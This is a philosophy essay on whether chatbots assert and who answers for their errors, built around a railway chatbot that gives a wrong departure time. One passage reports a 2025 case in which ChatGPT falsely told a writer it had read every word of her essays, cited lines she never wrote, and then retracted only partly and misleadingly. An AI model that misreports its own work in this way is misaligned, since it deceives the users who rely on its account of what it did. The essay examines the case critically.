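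Those who think no one stands behind the statement can accept the first option more easily than Löhr suggests. As Almotahari notes, people already talk of a printer "saying" the ink is low or a thermostat "thinking" the room is cold, and nobody concludes that printers make claims. The lack of a better verb does not show that the ordinary one is literally true. But people rely on chatbots in ways they do not rely on printers, and a traveller who misses a train because a chatbot gave her the wrong time will want more than to be told that it made no claim. She will probably turn to the railway, since it put the chatbot on its website and invited her to ask it questions. Löhr doubts that a chatbot's owner can take over what the chatbot seems to owe her.

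## The view that people and companies speak through the system

A traveller who takes her complaint to the railway treats the chatbot much as she would treat a recorded announcement, by holding the railway to the words. Several philosophers think all AI speech should be understood this way. The machine produces the words, but a person or organisation makes the assertion and answers for it. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, in which one party, the principal, asserts something through another, the proxy. If this view is right, the chatbot does not need a reputation or interests of its own, because the railway has both.

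### A child sent to buy flour

Nickel (2013) developed the idea in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, before today's chatbots existed. He was writing about programs that turn data into sentences, such as driving directions. Unlike a telephone, a navigation program helps to write the message it delivers, and its directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk may be ones that no human has ever considered. Nickel still thought it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion or a promise, since it cannot vouch for its own reliability. He therefore divided the author's role. The program supplies the content and wording, while a person or company makes the words count as a claim or a promise and bears what he calls ultimate responsibility.

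He compares this to a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to the shop for whole wheat flour. Bart does not know the exact price or remember the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa needs to speak and adapt only well enough to make the purchase. If anyone asks why she bought whole wheat flour, Bart is the one who has to answer.

The view also explains how a machine's output can be dishonest. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass the retailer's shops. The output is dishonest because the people behind the system intend to deceive drivers, even though the system itself has no such intention.

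Nickel wrote that responsibility lies with persons or companies "or with nobody at all", and that law and custom partly determine which. He foresaw that a company might exploit this uncertainty. For example, if its ticket-selling system overlooked a price rise, the company could say that the resulting agreements did not reflect its intentions and so did not bind it.

### What a police department is already committed to

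In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) explain how an organisation can make a claim that none of its members has thought of. If a state taxes income at six per cent, it is committed to demanding 3,000 dollars from someone who earns 50,000 before any official has heard of her. The tax collector who writes to her expresses a commitment the state already had.

Green and Michel argue that a machine could speak for an organisation. They first imagine a municipal system that photographs a car doing 100 kilometres an hour in an 80 zone and posts the driver a 50-euro fine. They doubt that this system asserts anything itself, because it has no representation of its goals. They then imagine police robots that patrol the road, question drivers about their circumstances, and choose between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They argue that these robots can make assertions as proxies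 for the police department, provided that what they say falls within the department's commitments. On this view, the robots need neither consciousness nor the complex intentions about a listener's beliefs that many theories of speech require.

Williams and Bayne describe the department as having adopted a "blanket endorsement" of whatever its system issues. This is broader than Green and Michel's condition, and the difference matters when the system makes a mistake. The railway's timetable commits it to 23:10, but its chatbot gives 23:40. If the chatbot speaks for the railway only when it repeats what the railway is already committed to, the railway has asserted nothing when the traveller wants to hold it to account. Blanket endorsement would cover the mistake, but companies that attach disclaimers to their chatbots have not adopted it.

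Defining the proxy's authority by subject makes more sense. The police department is then committed to whatever its robots say about speeding, and the railway to whatever its chatbot says about trains, whether or not it is true. Green and Michel seem to need a similar definition, since they hold that a tax official who falsifies a bill has lied on behalf of the state.

### Reading a script and interpreting a principal

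Press officers and other spokespeople are the ordinary human case of speaking for someone else. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* begins with Kevin Lewis, a spokesperson for Barack Obama, who read out a prepared denial that Obama had ordered surveillance of any American citizen. A spokesperson can speak for a principal only if the principal has authorised him and the audience understands the arrangement and knows who has been authorised. The spokesperson's words then commit the principal as if he had spoken them himself, even if he is asleep at the time. If the statement is a lie, the principal has lied, not the spokesperson.

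Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of speaking for another, because many spokespeople do more than read a script. Someone who only reads a script conveys the principal's assertion and hardly asserts anything herself, while someone free to interpret the principal makes her own claims about what the principal thinks. Suppose a reporter asks the railway's press officer whether late trains will run at Christmas, and she says that the company means to keep them. If the company has decided the opposite, the reporter has a complaint against both her and the railway. To speak in this second way, she must understand the company's position and have beliefs about it, and other people must be able to sanction her for getting it wrong.

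The proxy view was supposed to avoid placing those demands on the machine. Ludwig assigns responsibility differently, since he thinks a spokesperson who chooses her own words still speaks on the principal's behalf and not in her own voice. But he too requires her to have a certain mental state, because he says she is sincere only if she believes she is conveying what the principal wants to convey.

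Williams and Bayne conclude that the view fails whether a chatbot is compared to someone reading a script or to a press officer. The script comparison makes the chatbot no more of a speaker than a talking clock and doesn't account for how flexibly it converses. To be like a press officer, the chatbot would have to meet all the conditions that sceptics say it cannot meet.

This is a good argument against using proxies to show that chatbots are speakers, but it is weaker against the claim that companies speak through them. A shop's till that works out a price from a list and some discount rules is not reading a script, and it has no beliefs about what the shop thinks, yet the shop still uses it to tell customers what they owe. In the same way, a railway can arrange for a chatbot's answers about trains to count as the railway's word, whether or not the chatbot understands them. The railway then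 cannot blame the chatbot for misrepresenting its policy, as it could blame a press officer, because the chatbot, like the till, is not capable of misrepresenting anyone.

### Claims that no principal has seen

The till belongs to a shop that sets its own prices. Williams and Bayne, following Ori Freiman, object that a typical conversation with a general-purpose chatbot has no principal comparable to the shop. For example, when a student asks a chatbot why the Thirty Years' War lasted so long, no employee of the developer sees the answer, and the company has no view on the matter. Another student may get a different explanation a minute later.

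The answer could still be the company's statement even if nobody has seen it, because Bart has not seen the flour either. It could also be the company's statement if nobody there believes it. Ludwig gives the example of a chess club deciding whether to meet at the library on Fridays. Its members vote separately on whether the place is central, the time convenient and the facilities adequate. Each proposition wins two thirds of the votes, although no member accepts all three. The club can still sincerely announce that the library meets its criteria. Ludwig thinks a group's sincerity requires only that its members are jointly committed to acting in line with what the group has said.

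Courts are similarly flexible about whose mind contains an intention. *The Phantom Agent* describes how they infer or impute intent, and sometimes treat it as a useful fiction, to decide who is bound or to blame.

Ludwig's test gives different results for the railway and the developer. The railway plans its staffing and trains around the time of the last departure, so it treats that time as settled. The developer doesn't base any plans on its chatbot's account of the Thirty Years' War, and it would not be going back on its word if it published a book with the opposite thesis. The objection therefore succeeds against treating developers as the speakers of most of what general-purpose chatbots produce, but not against treating organisations as the speakers when they use chatbots to answer questions about their own business.

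Even there, a principal can disown some of what its proxy says. Ludwig allows this when a spokesperson exceeds her authority or adds details more specific than anything the principal intended. But he also suggests that in many contexts silence counts as endorsement, if the principal clearly knows what the spokesperson said and has had a chance to disavow it. A railway whose chatbot holds thousands of conversations a day knows about hardly any of them, but it does know about the 23:40 answer once the traveller has complained. If it then lets the chatbot keep giving that time, it can no longer claim that it never meant to say so.

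### Löhr's responsibility gap

Löhr agrees that companies sometimes speak through machines. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon is the one that owes her an apology. But he objects to extending this to everything a more sophisticated chatbot says.

The flour example can illustrate his worry. If Lisa tells the shopkeeper that it is raining, she is not speaking for her father, but she can answer for the remark herself, at least as far as an eight-year-old can. When a chatbot says something outside the task it was given, nobody seems able to answer for it.

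Löhr imagines an "Alexa 2.0" that runs a household and keeps its owner company. According to its manual, it is a learning system and may need about a year to adapt to her. One day it wrongly tells her that the sun is shining. Another day she asks it to turn the oven on at six but comes home to cold food. It also promises to buy a new product as soon as Amazon releases it, but doesn't. Amazon's technicians inspect the device, find nothing wrong, and tell her it still has to learn.

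Löhr thinks they are right, and that resenting Amazon for any of these errors would be out of place. He borrows the reasoning from Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 described a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias argued that the manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift would do after it had adapted to the building, so it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. Löhr does hold Amazon responsible if the assistant makes racist remarks or keeps making the same mistakes for months, because the product is then defective. He finds a gap in the case of a single false statement, because neither the company nor the chatbot seems to owe the listener what a human speaker would.

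Löhr therefore has to either deny that chatbots speak or widen the idea of responsibility to cover some of them. He prefers the second option, because users want to build on what a chatbot has told them and hold the chatbot to it.

The argument depends on the premise that a company is not answerable for individual errors made by a product that is still learning. That premise does not even apply to the station's chatbot, whose weights stay fixed while travellers use it, so the railway cannot ask travellers to be patient while the chatbot learns. Löhr's argument is stronger for assistants that change a great deal as one person uses them. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* predicts that such systems will become a blend of their design and their experience with a user, and that it may then be unclear who is responsible for what they do.

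A company's lack of control over particular sentences is a poor excuse for its chatbot's mistakes. A railway doesn't control each sentence its clerks say, and travellers still complain to it about what they were told. The railway can't predict which of its chatbot's answers will be wrong, but it can measure how often they are wrong before deciding to offer the service. A warning about mistakes in the manual shows that the company expected some. The warning may reduce what a user can reasonably demand, but she may still have grounds for complaint when one of those mistakes harms her.

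The law of agency, which governs when one party can bind another, also supports this view. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains that a principal can be responsible for an agent's acts if a reasonable outsider would believe the agent had authority for them. In most European civil law, according to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, a representative who exceeds the powers granted generally does not bind the principal, but there can be an exception if the representative appeared to have authority. A chatbot is not strictly an agent, since agency normally requires both sides to consent. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) argues that the deployer is still responsible, because the bot's acts would bind the deployer even if the law did recognise bots as agents.

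Löhr could reply that these are legal duties, whereas he is concerned with what one party to a conversation owes the other. But Amazon owes its apology for the socks to a particular customer, because she placed an order by talking to a machine. So a company can acquire duties to particular people through a chatbot's words, and something else must distinguish the chocolate case from the sunshine case. The difference is probably whether the company invited her to rely on the machine for that kind of thing. If Amazon advertised its assistant as a source of weather reports, she could reasonably complain to Amazon about the sunshine.

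Part of the gap remains, because a company can quite easily take on liability for what its system says but can take on only some of the duty to answer challenges. In the case of the forgotten purchase, Löhr points out that Amazon can establish whether the program is working but cannot say why it failed to place the order. Similarly, the railway can refund the traveller, apologise, and withdraw the claim about 23:40, but it cannot tell her which train the chatbot meant, or whether it meant any.

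Promises that a chatbot makes about itself are even harder to explain on this view. In Löhr's imagined example, an assistant is corrected about the time of a film and promises to be more careful in future. Amazon, whose product it is, has made no such promise and does not know that the assistant has, so the user seems to have received a promise that no person or company made. The idea of responsibility need not be widened to deal with this, since the company could also stop its product from making promises that neither of them can keep.

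### Putting one's name to AI text

A principal is much easier to identify when a person publishes a model's text under her own name. She is speaking for herself in words she didn't draft, as a politician does when delivering a speechwriter's speech. If she presents the text as true, readers can ask her to defend it and blame her if it is false, even if she never read it. If she instead labels it as a model's output, she is quoting it and vouches only for its source.

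Her name therefore commits her to the claims, but it doesn't show that anyone has thought about them. Benson-Tilsen raises this objection in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, though he accepts that it weakens to the extent that she would have changed the text wherever she found it wrong.

The amount of editing is only a rough sign of this. Suppose two station managers each ask a model to draft a notice about weekend trains. One rewrites nearly every sentence to improve the tone, without checking the departure times. The other checks every time against the timetable, finds them all correct, and changes nothing. Travellers can rely on the times in the second notice because its manager would have corrected any errors, but the times in the first may be wrong.

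Benson-Tilsen doubts that honest adoption of this kind will happen often. He argues that if a model's text contains something surprising and the person has not investigated it, she does not know enough to publish it. If she has investigated it, he thinks she could write something better and more interesting herself. If nothing in the text is surprising, he questions why she would post it. But a notice about weekend trains is worth posting even though it should contain no surprises. An engineer who has spent a month tracing a fault may also know exactly what caused it but write badly, or be writing in a foreign language. She loses little by letting a model write the text, provided she checks that it matches what she found.

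To meet that proviso, she has to do more than confirm facts. A model can change "the fault probably lies in the relay" to "the fault lies in the relay" while keeping every technical term correct. She has to notice that the claim is now stronger and decide whether she is willing to defend it. She also has to understand the text well enough to explain it, since a reader who finds a sentence ambiguous will ask her, not the model. If she can answer only by pasting the question back into the chatbot, she cannot perform the duty she has taken on.

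She has to check sentences about herself differently. If the draft includes "I have seen this fault many times", she cannot confirm it in a reference work, and improving the style will not make it true. She must delete the sentence unless she has seen the fault many times. The same goes for sentences about her doubts, or about alternatives she considered and rejected. Benson-Tilsen wants to be able to ask writers about such things, and a writer who never had the doubts will have to invent her answers.

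Someone can check a notice or a technical report in this way because they can read the whole text before anyone relies on it, but no one can do this for a chatbot that answers thousands of travellers as they type. A railway that wants to stand behind the chatbot's answers has to decide to do so before seeing them, based mostly on how often the system is right.

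## The view that reliable outputs are enough

Suppose a railway published test results showing that its chatbot gets train times wrong less often than its clerks do. A traveller who wants to catch the last train could use those results herself, and a true answer will get her home whether or not anyone is accountable for it. On this view, listeners need true statements and some idea of how often a source is wrong. A speaker who takes on commitments can supply both, and so can a well-tested machine.

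### Informants and mere sources

In *Group Testimony?*, Fricker retells a story that the philosopher Edward Craig used to explain why people have a concept of knowledge. People in an imaginary early society need true beliefs to survive, but they cannot find out everything for themselves. They have to draw on what others know, so they need to tell good informants from bad ones. A good informant is likely to be right, is open with others and shows recognisable signs of both. An example is someone up a tree who can see whether a predator is coming.

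Craig distinguished informants, who tell us things and whom we can question, from mere sources of information, such as clocks and barometers, which we can only read. People can be mere sources too. If a man comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose, a friend can work out that the afternoon was sunny, although he has told her nothing. Fricker thinks he is still a mere source for his friend if she overhears him telling someone else that he forgot the sun cream.

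In Craig's story, the need for true beliefs comes first, and informants matter because they meet it. That suits reliabilists, who judge a belief by how reliably the process behind it leads to the truth. They can add that accountability seems to work by making speakers more reliable. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, explains that speakers who expect listeners to demand reasons will try to say only what they can justify. If commitment helps listeners only in this indirect way, a measured error rate gives them the same benefit directly. They can then rely on a speaker with no reputation at stake, just as they can rely on a thermometer that has been checked against an accurate one.

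### A teacher who does not believe her lesson

Many philosophers have held that a speaker can pass on knowledge only if she has it herself. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey argues against this with a case that Carter and Nickel quote in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella, a schoolteacher, believes in creationism on faith and admits that the scientific evidence is against her. She thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't believe this, and therefore doesn't know it, yet her pupils seem to learn it from her. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2008) summarizes Lackey's conclusion as the view that a person's reliability as a speaker matters, not her reliability as a believer. If that is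 right, people could learn from a language model even if it believes nothing.

Paul Faulkner replied that somebody earlier in the chain, such as the teachers who taught Stella, did know about human evolution, and that she merely passes their knowledge on. Carter and Nickel answered with a case in which nobody in the chain believes the claim. A physicist whose religion denies that a certain particle exists observes it in a well-run experiment and writes up the result. The journal sends the paper to two referees of the same faith, who repeat the experiment and confirm the result. Stella then teaches it to her physics class. Everyone in the chain followed sound methods, and it is hard to deny that the pupils now know that the particle exists.

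Robert Audi raised a different difficulty. If Stella would teach whatever her school required, true or false, her pupils are merely lucky that it required something true. If they have reason to think the school requires only truths, their belief rests partly on that reason and not on her word alone. Carter and Nickel avoid this difficulty by having Stella choose the material for an optional course. A chatbot is closer to Audi's version of Stella, since it will often repeat whatever its deployer has put in its instructions. But a reliabilist can accept that a traveller's belief rests partly on what she knows about how the railway tests its chatbot. He cares much more about whether she has good reason to think the answer true than about whether her belief counts as purely testimonial.

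Stella's case is weaker evidence that listeners can do without an accountable speaker. Her pupils can ask how she knows, and she can show them the books. If she misread her notes, she can correct herself the next day, and parents can complain to the school. She has taken responsibility for a claim she doesn't believe, so the case shows that pupils can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks the belief, but it doesn't show that they can gain it from one who has made no commitment.

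Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, describes a speaker whose standards are so high that even her speculations are right more often than most people's assertions. A listener who has kept a record of her speculations can reasonably believe the next one, although she hasn't claimed any authority for it. Goldberg adds that the further a statement falls short of an assertion, the more work the listener has to do before learning from it. The listener in his example has done that work by keeping the record. A railway that tells users to check everything its chatbot says leaves the same work to them, and most travellers have no record to consult.

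People learn the time from station clocks they have never tested. In later work, Goldberg explains reliance on instruments through social practices and the expectations they support. A traveller can reasonably expect a station clock to be right because railways generally keep their clocks accurate. She needn't know who maintains the clock, but she depends on someone doing so. The reliability view therefore requires people to test and maintain a chatbot, even if it does not require anyone to assert the content of the chatbot's sentences.

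### What a speaker's word adds

Defenders of the assurance theory think all this leaves out the ordinary case in which one person takes another's word for something. Richard Moran compares two ways of showing a friend that a murder took place in a park. A photograph is evidence by itself, whereas a sketch, as *Understanding that We're Getting Told* explains, gives the friend a reason to believe in the murder only through the beliefs and intentions of the person who drew it. Moran thinks telling is like sketching. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* he argues that a speaker makes a statement a reason to believe, of a different kind from ordinary evidence, by openly taking responsibility for its truth.

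*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) describes telling as an invitation. Suppose a man plainly needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. She means him to gain a right to believe it simply by recognising that she is offering him one. If he understands her but treats her words as no reason to believe it, he slights her, unless he doubts something other than her, such as her watch, which he has seen her bang against a lamp-post. If he accepts the invitation and someone later challenges his belief, he can hold her responsible for producing a reason. He could also ignore the invitation and believe her because she is usually right, but Hinchman says he would then be treating her as a "truth-gauge".

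Like a sketch, a chatbot's answer can depict something that never happened. A sketch is worth believing when someone takes responsibility for it. If no one takes responsibility for a chatbot's answer, its users need evidence of how often such answers are true, much as they would for a drawing they found in the street.

Someone who takes another person's word can also pass challenges back to the speaker, as Brandom's porter refers the doubtful passenger to the clerk. Benjamin McMyler, whose argument Nickel reports, thinks this would make no sense if the clerk's words were only evidence, since people who draw conclusions from evidence have to defend those conclusions themselves. A traveller who relies on a published error rate is in that position. If her companion doubts that the last train leaves at 23:40, she can cite the rate, but she has to defend her own judgement that it applies tonight.

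Lackey replies that assurance alone doesn't give anyone knowledge. A thoroughly unreliable speaker can vouch for many claims without giving listeners any reason to believe them. If assurance theorists add that the speaker must also be trustworthy, Lackey thinks the trustworthiness alone explains how listeners gain knowledge. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, illustrates the problem by comparing assurances with promises. A man who irresponsibly promises to weed a garden is still bound by his promise, but if he irresponsibly assures someone that it rained in Portland, he gives her no good reason to believe that it did, as Moran himself accepts.

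Nickel gives a real case of misplaced reliance on assurances. In 2011 it emerged that Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean, had based much of his scientific work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students who had no part in the fraud had believed him. By ordinary standards they had good reason to, because he was highly trained, journals had vetted his work, and he had a reputation to defend. Nickel concludes that science needs independent checks, which reduce the need to rely on assurances. The case also counts against relying on stakes, because Stapel made false statements for years despite having a great deal to lose.

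Fricker defends the assurance theory but concedes a good deal to Lackey. In one of Lackey's examples, Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair, and Earl overhears. Fricker agrees that Kate's and Earl's beliefs may be equally well supported if they know the same things about Ben. She also agrees that assurance cannot make up for missing trustworthiness. A dentist who pauses with the drill running to assure his patient that he is qualified only makes her more nervous. But Fricker thinks Kate has a different kind of reason from Earl, because Ben has accepted responsibility for what she believes. If he lied, he betrayed her but only let Earl down.

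This gives Lackey most of what she wants to say about knowledge. The remaining difference between Kate and Earl is mainly in what Ben owes them.

### A thousand statements

An invented example helps to separate what a speaker owes listeners from how often the speaker is right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 statements, of which 30 are false, and nobody corrects any of them. A person also makes 1,000 statements, of which 60 are false, but she corrects 40 of them when listeners question her. The system is more accurate at first, at 97 per cent to her 94. After her corrections she has 20 errors left and is more accurate, at 98 per cent to the system's 97.

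A reliabilist can accept this arithmetic, which seems to favour speakers who answer challenges, and say that it measures the reliability of a longer process. Gerken, in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, describes Goldberg's proposal that the reliability of a listener's belief depends partly on the thinking that produced the speaker's statement. A reliabilist can also extend the process forwards to include listeners' questions and the corrections they receive. Goldberg does not extend the process into machines, and in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* (2012) he defends treating reliance on a clock differently from reliance on a speaker. But anyone can count the errors that remain after users have questioned a machine, whether or not the machine's workings are part of how those users form beliefs.

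The longer count also has to include the harm that questioning does. Suppose that the person, when pressed, withdraws 15 true statements as well. With her 20 uncorrected errors, listeners are then misled on 35 points, compared with the system's 30. Corrections can also come too late. If she withdraws nothing true but 15 of her 40 corrections arrive after the train has left, 35 travellers have still acted on a false time. Readiness to back down is therefore not an advantage in itself, and experiments on how chatbots respond to challenges have to measure both how often they correct false statements and how often they withdraw true ones.

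Now suppose that engineers improve the system so that it corrects 15 of its 30 errors when users question it. That leaves 15 uncorrected, fewer than the woman's 20, so a traveller who only wants the right time should probably ask the system. But the travellers it misleads are still in a different position from those she misleads. Each of the 20 can go back to her, and she owes them an explanation and perhaps amends. The number of errors doesn't settle whether anyone owes anything to the 15 travellers the system misled.

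A speaker can also suffer a loss without making amends to the listener. Shapiro notes that a real guarantee commits the person who gives it to compensating the other party, whereas the forfeit in Peirce's account of assertion need not go to the listener. A clerk may lose his good name over a mistake, but the traveller has still paid for her taxi. A refund would cover the fare but, like an insurer's payout for a missed connection, it would leave her without an explanation.

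The clerk owes that explanation to her in particular because she was the one he told, as in Löhr's example of the bank's opening hours. Townsend notes in *Trust and commitment in collective testimony* (2020) that Moran holds a similar view, on which a speaker gives the listener a right to complain if the statement turns out to be false. A reliabilist can fairly answer that such rights belong to ethics and that his theory is about knowledge, but this means that reliability alone cannot make anyone accountable for a statement.

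### Trusting and relying

The philosopher Annette Baier illustrated a similar difference with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Fricker adds that it would have been different if a neighbour had asked him the time and he had read it off a watch he knew was faulty without warning her. She could have resented it, because she had trusted him to tell her and he had accepted that trust by answering.

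Baier thought that trust depends on another person's goodwill, but Richard Holton gave counterexamples. An estranged husband and wife may have little goodwill left and still trust each other with the children, while a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Fricker suggests that when people trust someone, they rely on that person to act competently and for the right sorts of reason. On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it.

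Hawley's account fits the station example better. Kant had made no commitment to his neighbours about when he would go out, so they could rely on him but not trust him. A traveller can trust the clerk if she believes he has committed himself to the time he gave her, even if she has no idea why he gives correct times and he does it only to keep his job. When a chatbot gives her the time, she can trust the railway to answer for it if the railway has taken on that responsibility. If nobody has, she can only rely on the output, and if it is wrong she can be annoyed but has no one to resent.

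People sometimes do more than rely on chatbots. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) observes that users argue with them, accept their corrections and become frustrated when they are evasive. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated, he says, but do not ask whether it is honest. He concludes that in ordinary conversation people treat AI systems as informants on most subjects. His evidence comes mainly from introspection and from how companies design their products, and he doesn't offer it as formal social science. Even if he is right about how users behave, their behaviour shows what they expect, not whether anyone has undertaken to meet that expectation. But a company that designs its chatbot to apologise has encouraged users to expect an informant, so it is harder for the company to insist later that they were only reading an instrument.

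In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) rejects both models and suggests a separate category of technology-based beliefs. This category may better describe how people come to believe what chatbots tell them, but people would still need to know how often the answers are wrong and whom to ask for an explanation.

### When a track record misleads

An overall error rate can mislead even someone who only wants true answers. The system's 30 errors in 1,000 might consist of 9 errors in 900 answers about ordinary services and 21 in 100 answers about nights with engineering works. A traveller who asks about one of those nights then has a 21 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer, although the published rate is 3 per cent. Publishing separate rates would help her, but only for kinds of question that someone has thought to test. The record also becomes less useful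 when the developer replaces the model's weights, because the tests were run on the old model.

A record also depends on what its compilers count as correct. Nickel adapts an example from the philosopher Krista Lawlor in which Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are still edible. A device that read Serena's mind could tell him that she thinks so, but he may have had food poisoning recently and want a stricter standard than hers. If she tells him they are edible, she can take responsibility for answering by his standard. Similarly, testers may mark 23:10 as a correct answer even though a passenger who needs help boarding has to arrive by 22:50. A clerk who sees that she uses a wheelchair can tell her the earlier time without being asked. A chatbot could learn of her needs in conversation, but the published rate won't measure how well it accounts for them unless the testers checked for that.

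Some errors never reach the record. The traveller finds out the same night that the last train has gone, and her complaint can become part of the chatbot's record. A student who gets a poor explanation of why the Thirty Years' War lasted so long may repeat it for years without discovering the mistake. If the developer counts complaints, the chatbot will look reliable on the questions where users cannot tell when it is wrong. The same problem arises with human experts. As Stapel's colleagues discovered, a long list of published results is weak evidence of reliability if nobody has checked the data. When feedback is this scarce, listeners have more reason to want a source that can show its grounds, so that they or someone better qualified can examine them.

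Errors that one model gives to all its users are harder to notice, because asking again may not reveal them. Suppose a traveller asks two clerks, each of whom is wrong 6 times in 100, independently of the other. Both will be wrong about 36 times in 10,000, so the traveller can be fairly confident if they agree. A chatbot that is wrong 3 times in 100 is more reliable than either clerk, but if its mistakes come from its weights or an outdated timetable file, a second conversation will repeat them, and both answers will be wrong about 300 times in 10,000. Because a model's replies are partly random, asking again will expose some mistakes, but not those it makes every time.

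Shared errors also change who suffers and when. A clerk who misremembers the timetable misleads the people at his own window, while a faulty chatbot can mislead passengers at every station on the line. If the same number of people ask about the last train every night of the year, an error rate of 3 per cent could mean a few wrong answers each night, or it could mean that everyone gets the right time except on eleven nights, when everyone who asks misses the train.

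## The view that AI systems meet the conditions in part

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are proto-assertors, whose output has some of the features of assertion, or has them only partly, as the speech of small children does. A traveller who doubts a station clock can only compare it with another clock, but if she doubts the railway's chatbot, she can type "are you sure about 23:40?" and get a reply, perhaps with a reason and perhaps with a different time. Anyone who regards the chatbot purely as an instrument has to treat this exchange as an elaborate way of taking a second reading, while Williams and Bayne think there is more to it.

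### Reasons to think that chatbots assert

Williams and Bayne begin with the claim that fine-tuning can give a model's outputs the function of informing people. People keep using chatbots largely because the outputs are informative often enough. Many philosophers describe assertion similarly, as speech that aims at truth or serves to produce true beliefs. But station clocks also exist because they inform people, so this function alone cannot distinguish a chatbot from an instrument.

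Chatbots also seem to do several different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings, quoting people and making up stories. If the traveller asks the railway's chatbot for a short story about a missed train, and the last train in the story leaves at 23:40, she has no complaint when the real one leaves at 23:10. Researchers who worry about "hallucination", in which a model presents falsehoods as facts, already assume that it presents some outputs as facts and others as something else. A clock, by contrast, cannot show 23:40 as a guess or as part of a story.

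The third reason bears most directly on accountability. Williams and Bayne think that advanced chatbots defend, explain and retract their claims much as listeners expect an asserter to, impressively though far from perfectly. They say this behaviour makes a much better initial case for treating chatbots as asserters than anyone could make for thermometers or recorded messages, though they do not infer that whatever behaves like an asserter must be one.

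The behaviour can be misleading. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading her essays, it answered that it was reading every word, and it cited lines she had not written. When she objected, it gave a long explanation that admitted it had been unable to open one of the essays but falsely implied that it had read some of the others. ChatGPT defended its claim and then retracted it, but neither response told Guinzburg what had happened.

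### Toddlers and first steps

Williams and Bayne set four objections against these reasons: chatbots do not understand their own sentences, have no beliefs or intentions, cannot work out what other people are thinking, and are not subject to the norms of assertion. They think the objections are serious but point out that a small child has trouble with the same four requirements. A toddler whose father asks what she did today may answer "zoo!". This is much like her older brother saying that they went to the zoo, yet it is hard to say whether she has asserted it. She may also call out "dino!" at the right pictures with only a confused idea of what a dinosaur is.

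Williams and Bayne compare meeting the conditions in part with learning to walk. A child who manages a few hesitant steps is no longer just a crawler but is not quite a walker, and it would be pointless to insist that she must be one or the other. Green and Michel, however, doubt that anything can be a speech act in part, because they take promising, asserting and betting to be all-or-nothing. Williams and Bayne reply that each child would then have to become able to assert things suddenly, at some particular moment, and they find it more plausible that the ability arrives bit by bit.

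They are probably right about the ability to assert, but Green and Michel may still be right about the act of asserting. People learn gradually how to make contracts, yet a contract that needs two signatures and has only one is not half binding. Similarly, a chatbot could have much of what it takes to assert things without anyone being partly committed to 23:40.

### How the objections become matters of degree

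The objection about understanding is that a system trained only on text could not grasp words such as "red", "angry" or "love". Williams and Bayne answer that understanding comes in degrees and does not always depend on the senses. Grasping "infinity" or "gene" mostly requires knowing what inferences the word allows, and a blind person can partly understand "red" in the same way. Researchers have also found structures inside text-trained models that correspond to structures in the world, and leading models now process images and sound as well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, but denies that they have the embodiment or stable internal state that human-like understanding would need. A chatbot that gives train times needs little of what is missing. It has to connect a departure time with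 when a passenger must reach the platform, which does not require a body.

Assertion requires more than understanding. The philosopher Bernard Williams tied assertion to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes, so on his view only a speaker capable of belief can assert. The link between assertion and belief also underlies Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "the train has left, but I don't believe it has". *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examines this paradox in language models.

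Williams and Bayne respond that belief itself has borderline cases, such as delusions and the states of animals, and that models may have similar in-between states. They cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns in the internal activity of two models from Meta's LLaMA family that tracked whether a statement was true. When the experimenters shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa. Todd and colleagues found compact internal states that represent tasks, such as translating into Spanish or naming a country's capital, and could start or interrupt a task by altering the state. The first result is decent evidence for something belief-like, because the model's sensitivity to truth affects what it does. The second is weaker evidence of intention, because a state that sets a model to a general task, such as naming capitals,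 falls short of an intention to tell a particular traveller when her train leaves.

The objection about other minds comes from theories such as Paul Grice's, on which a speaker intends to produce a belief in the listener, intends the listener to recognise this, and intends the belief to arise partly because of that recognition. Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* argues that language models cannot perform any speech acts because they cannot learn causal relations, and understanding other minds means understanding what causes people to act as they do. The claim that models cannot learn causal relations is now hard to accept, since they regularly trace faults through large programs and repair them, which involves working out what causes what. Williams and Bayne make a more modest reply. They grant that studies up to 2024 found models' reasoning about other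 minds brittle, but argue that children under three arguably lack Grice's nested intentions too, and that adults often talk without forming them. Proto-assertion may require only some sensitivity to what the listener knows and needs.

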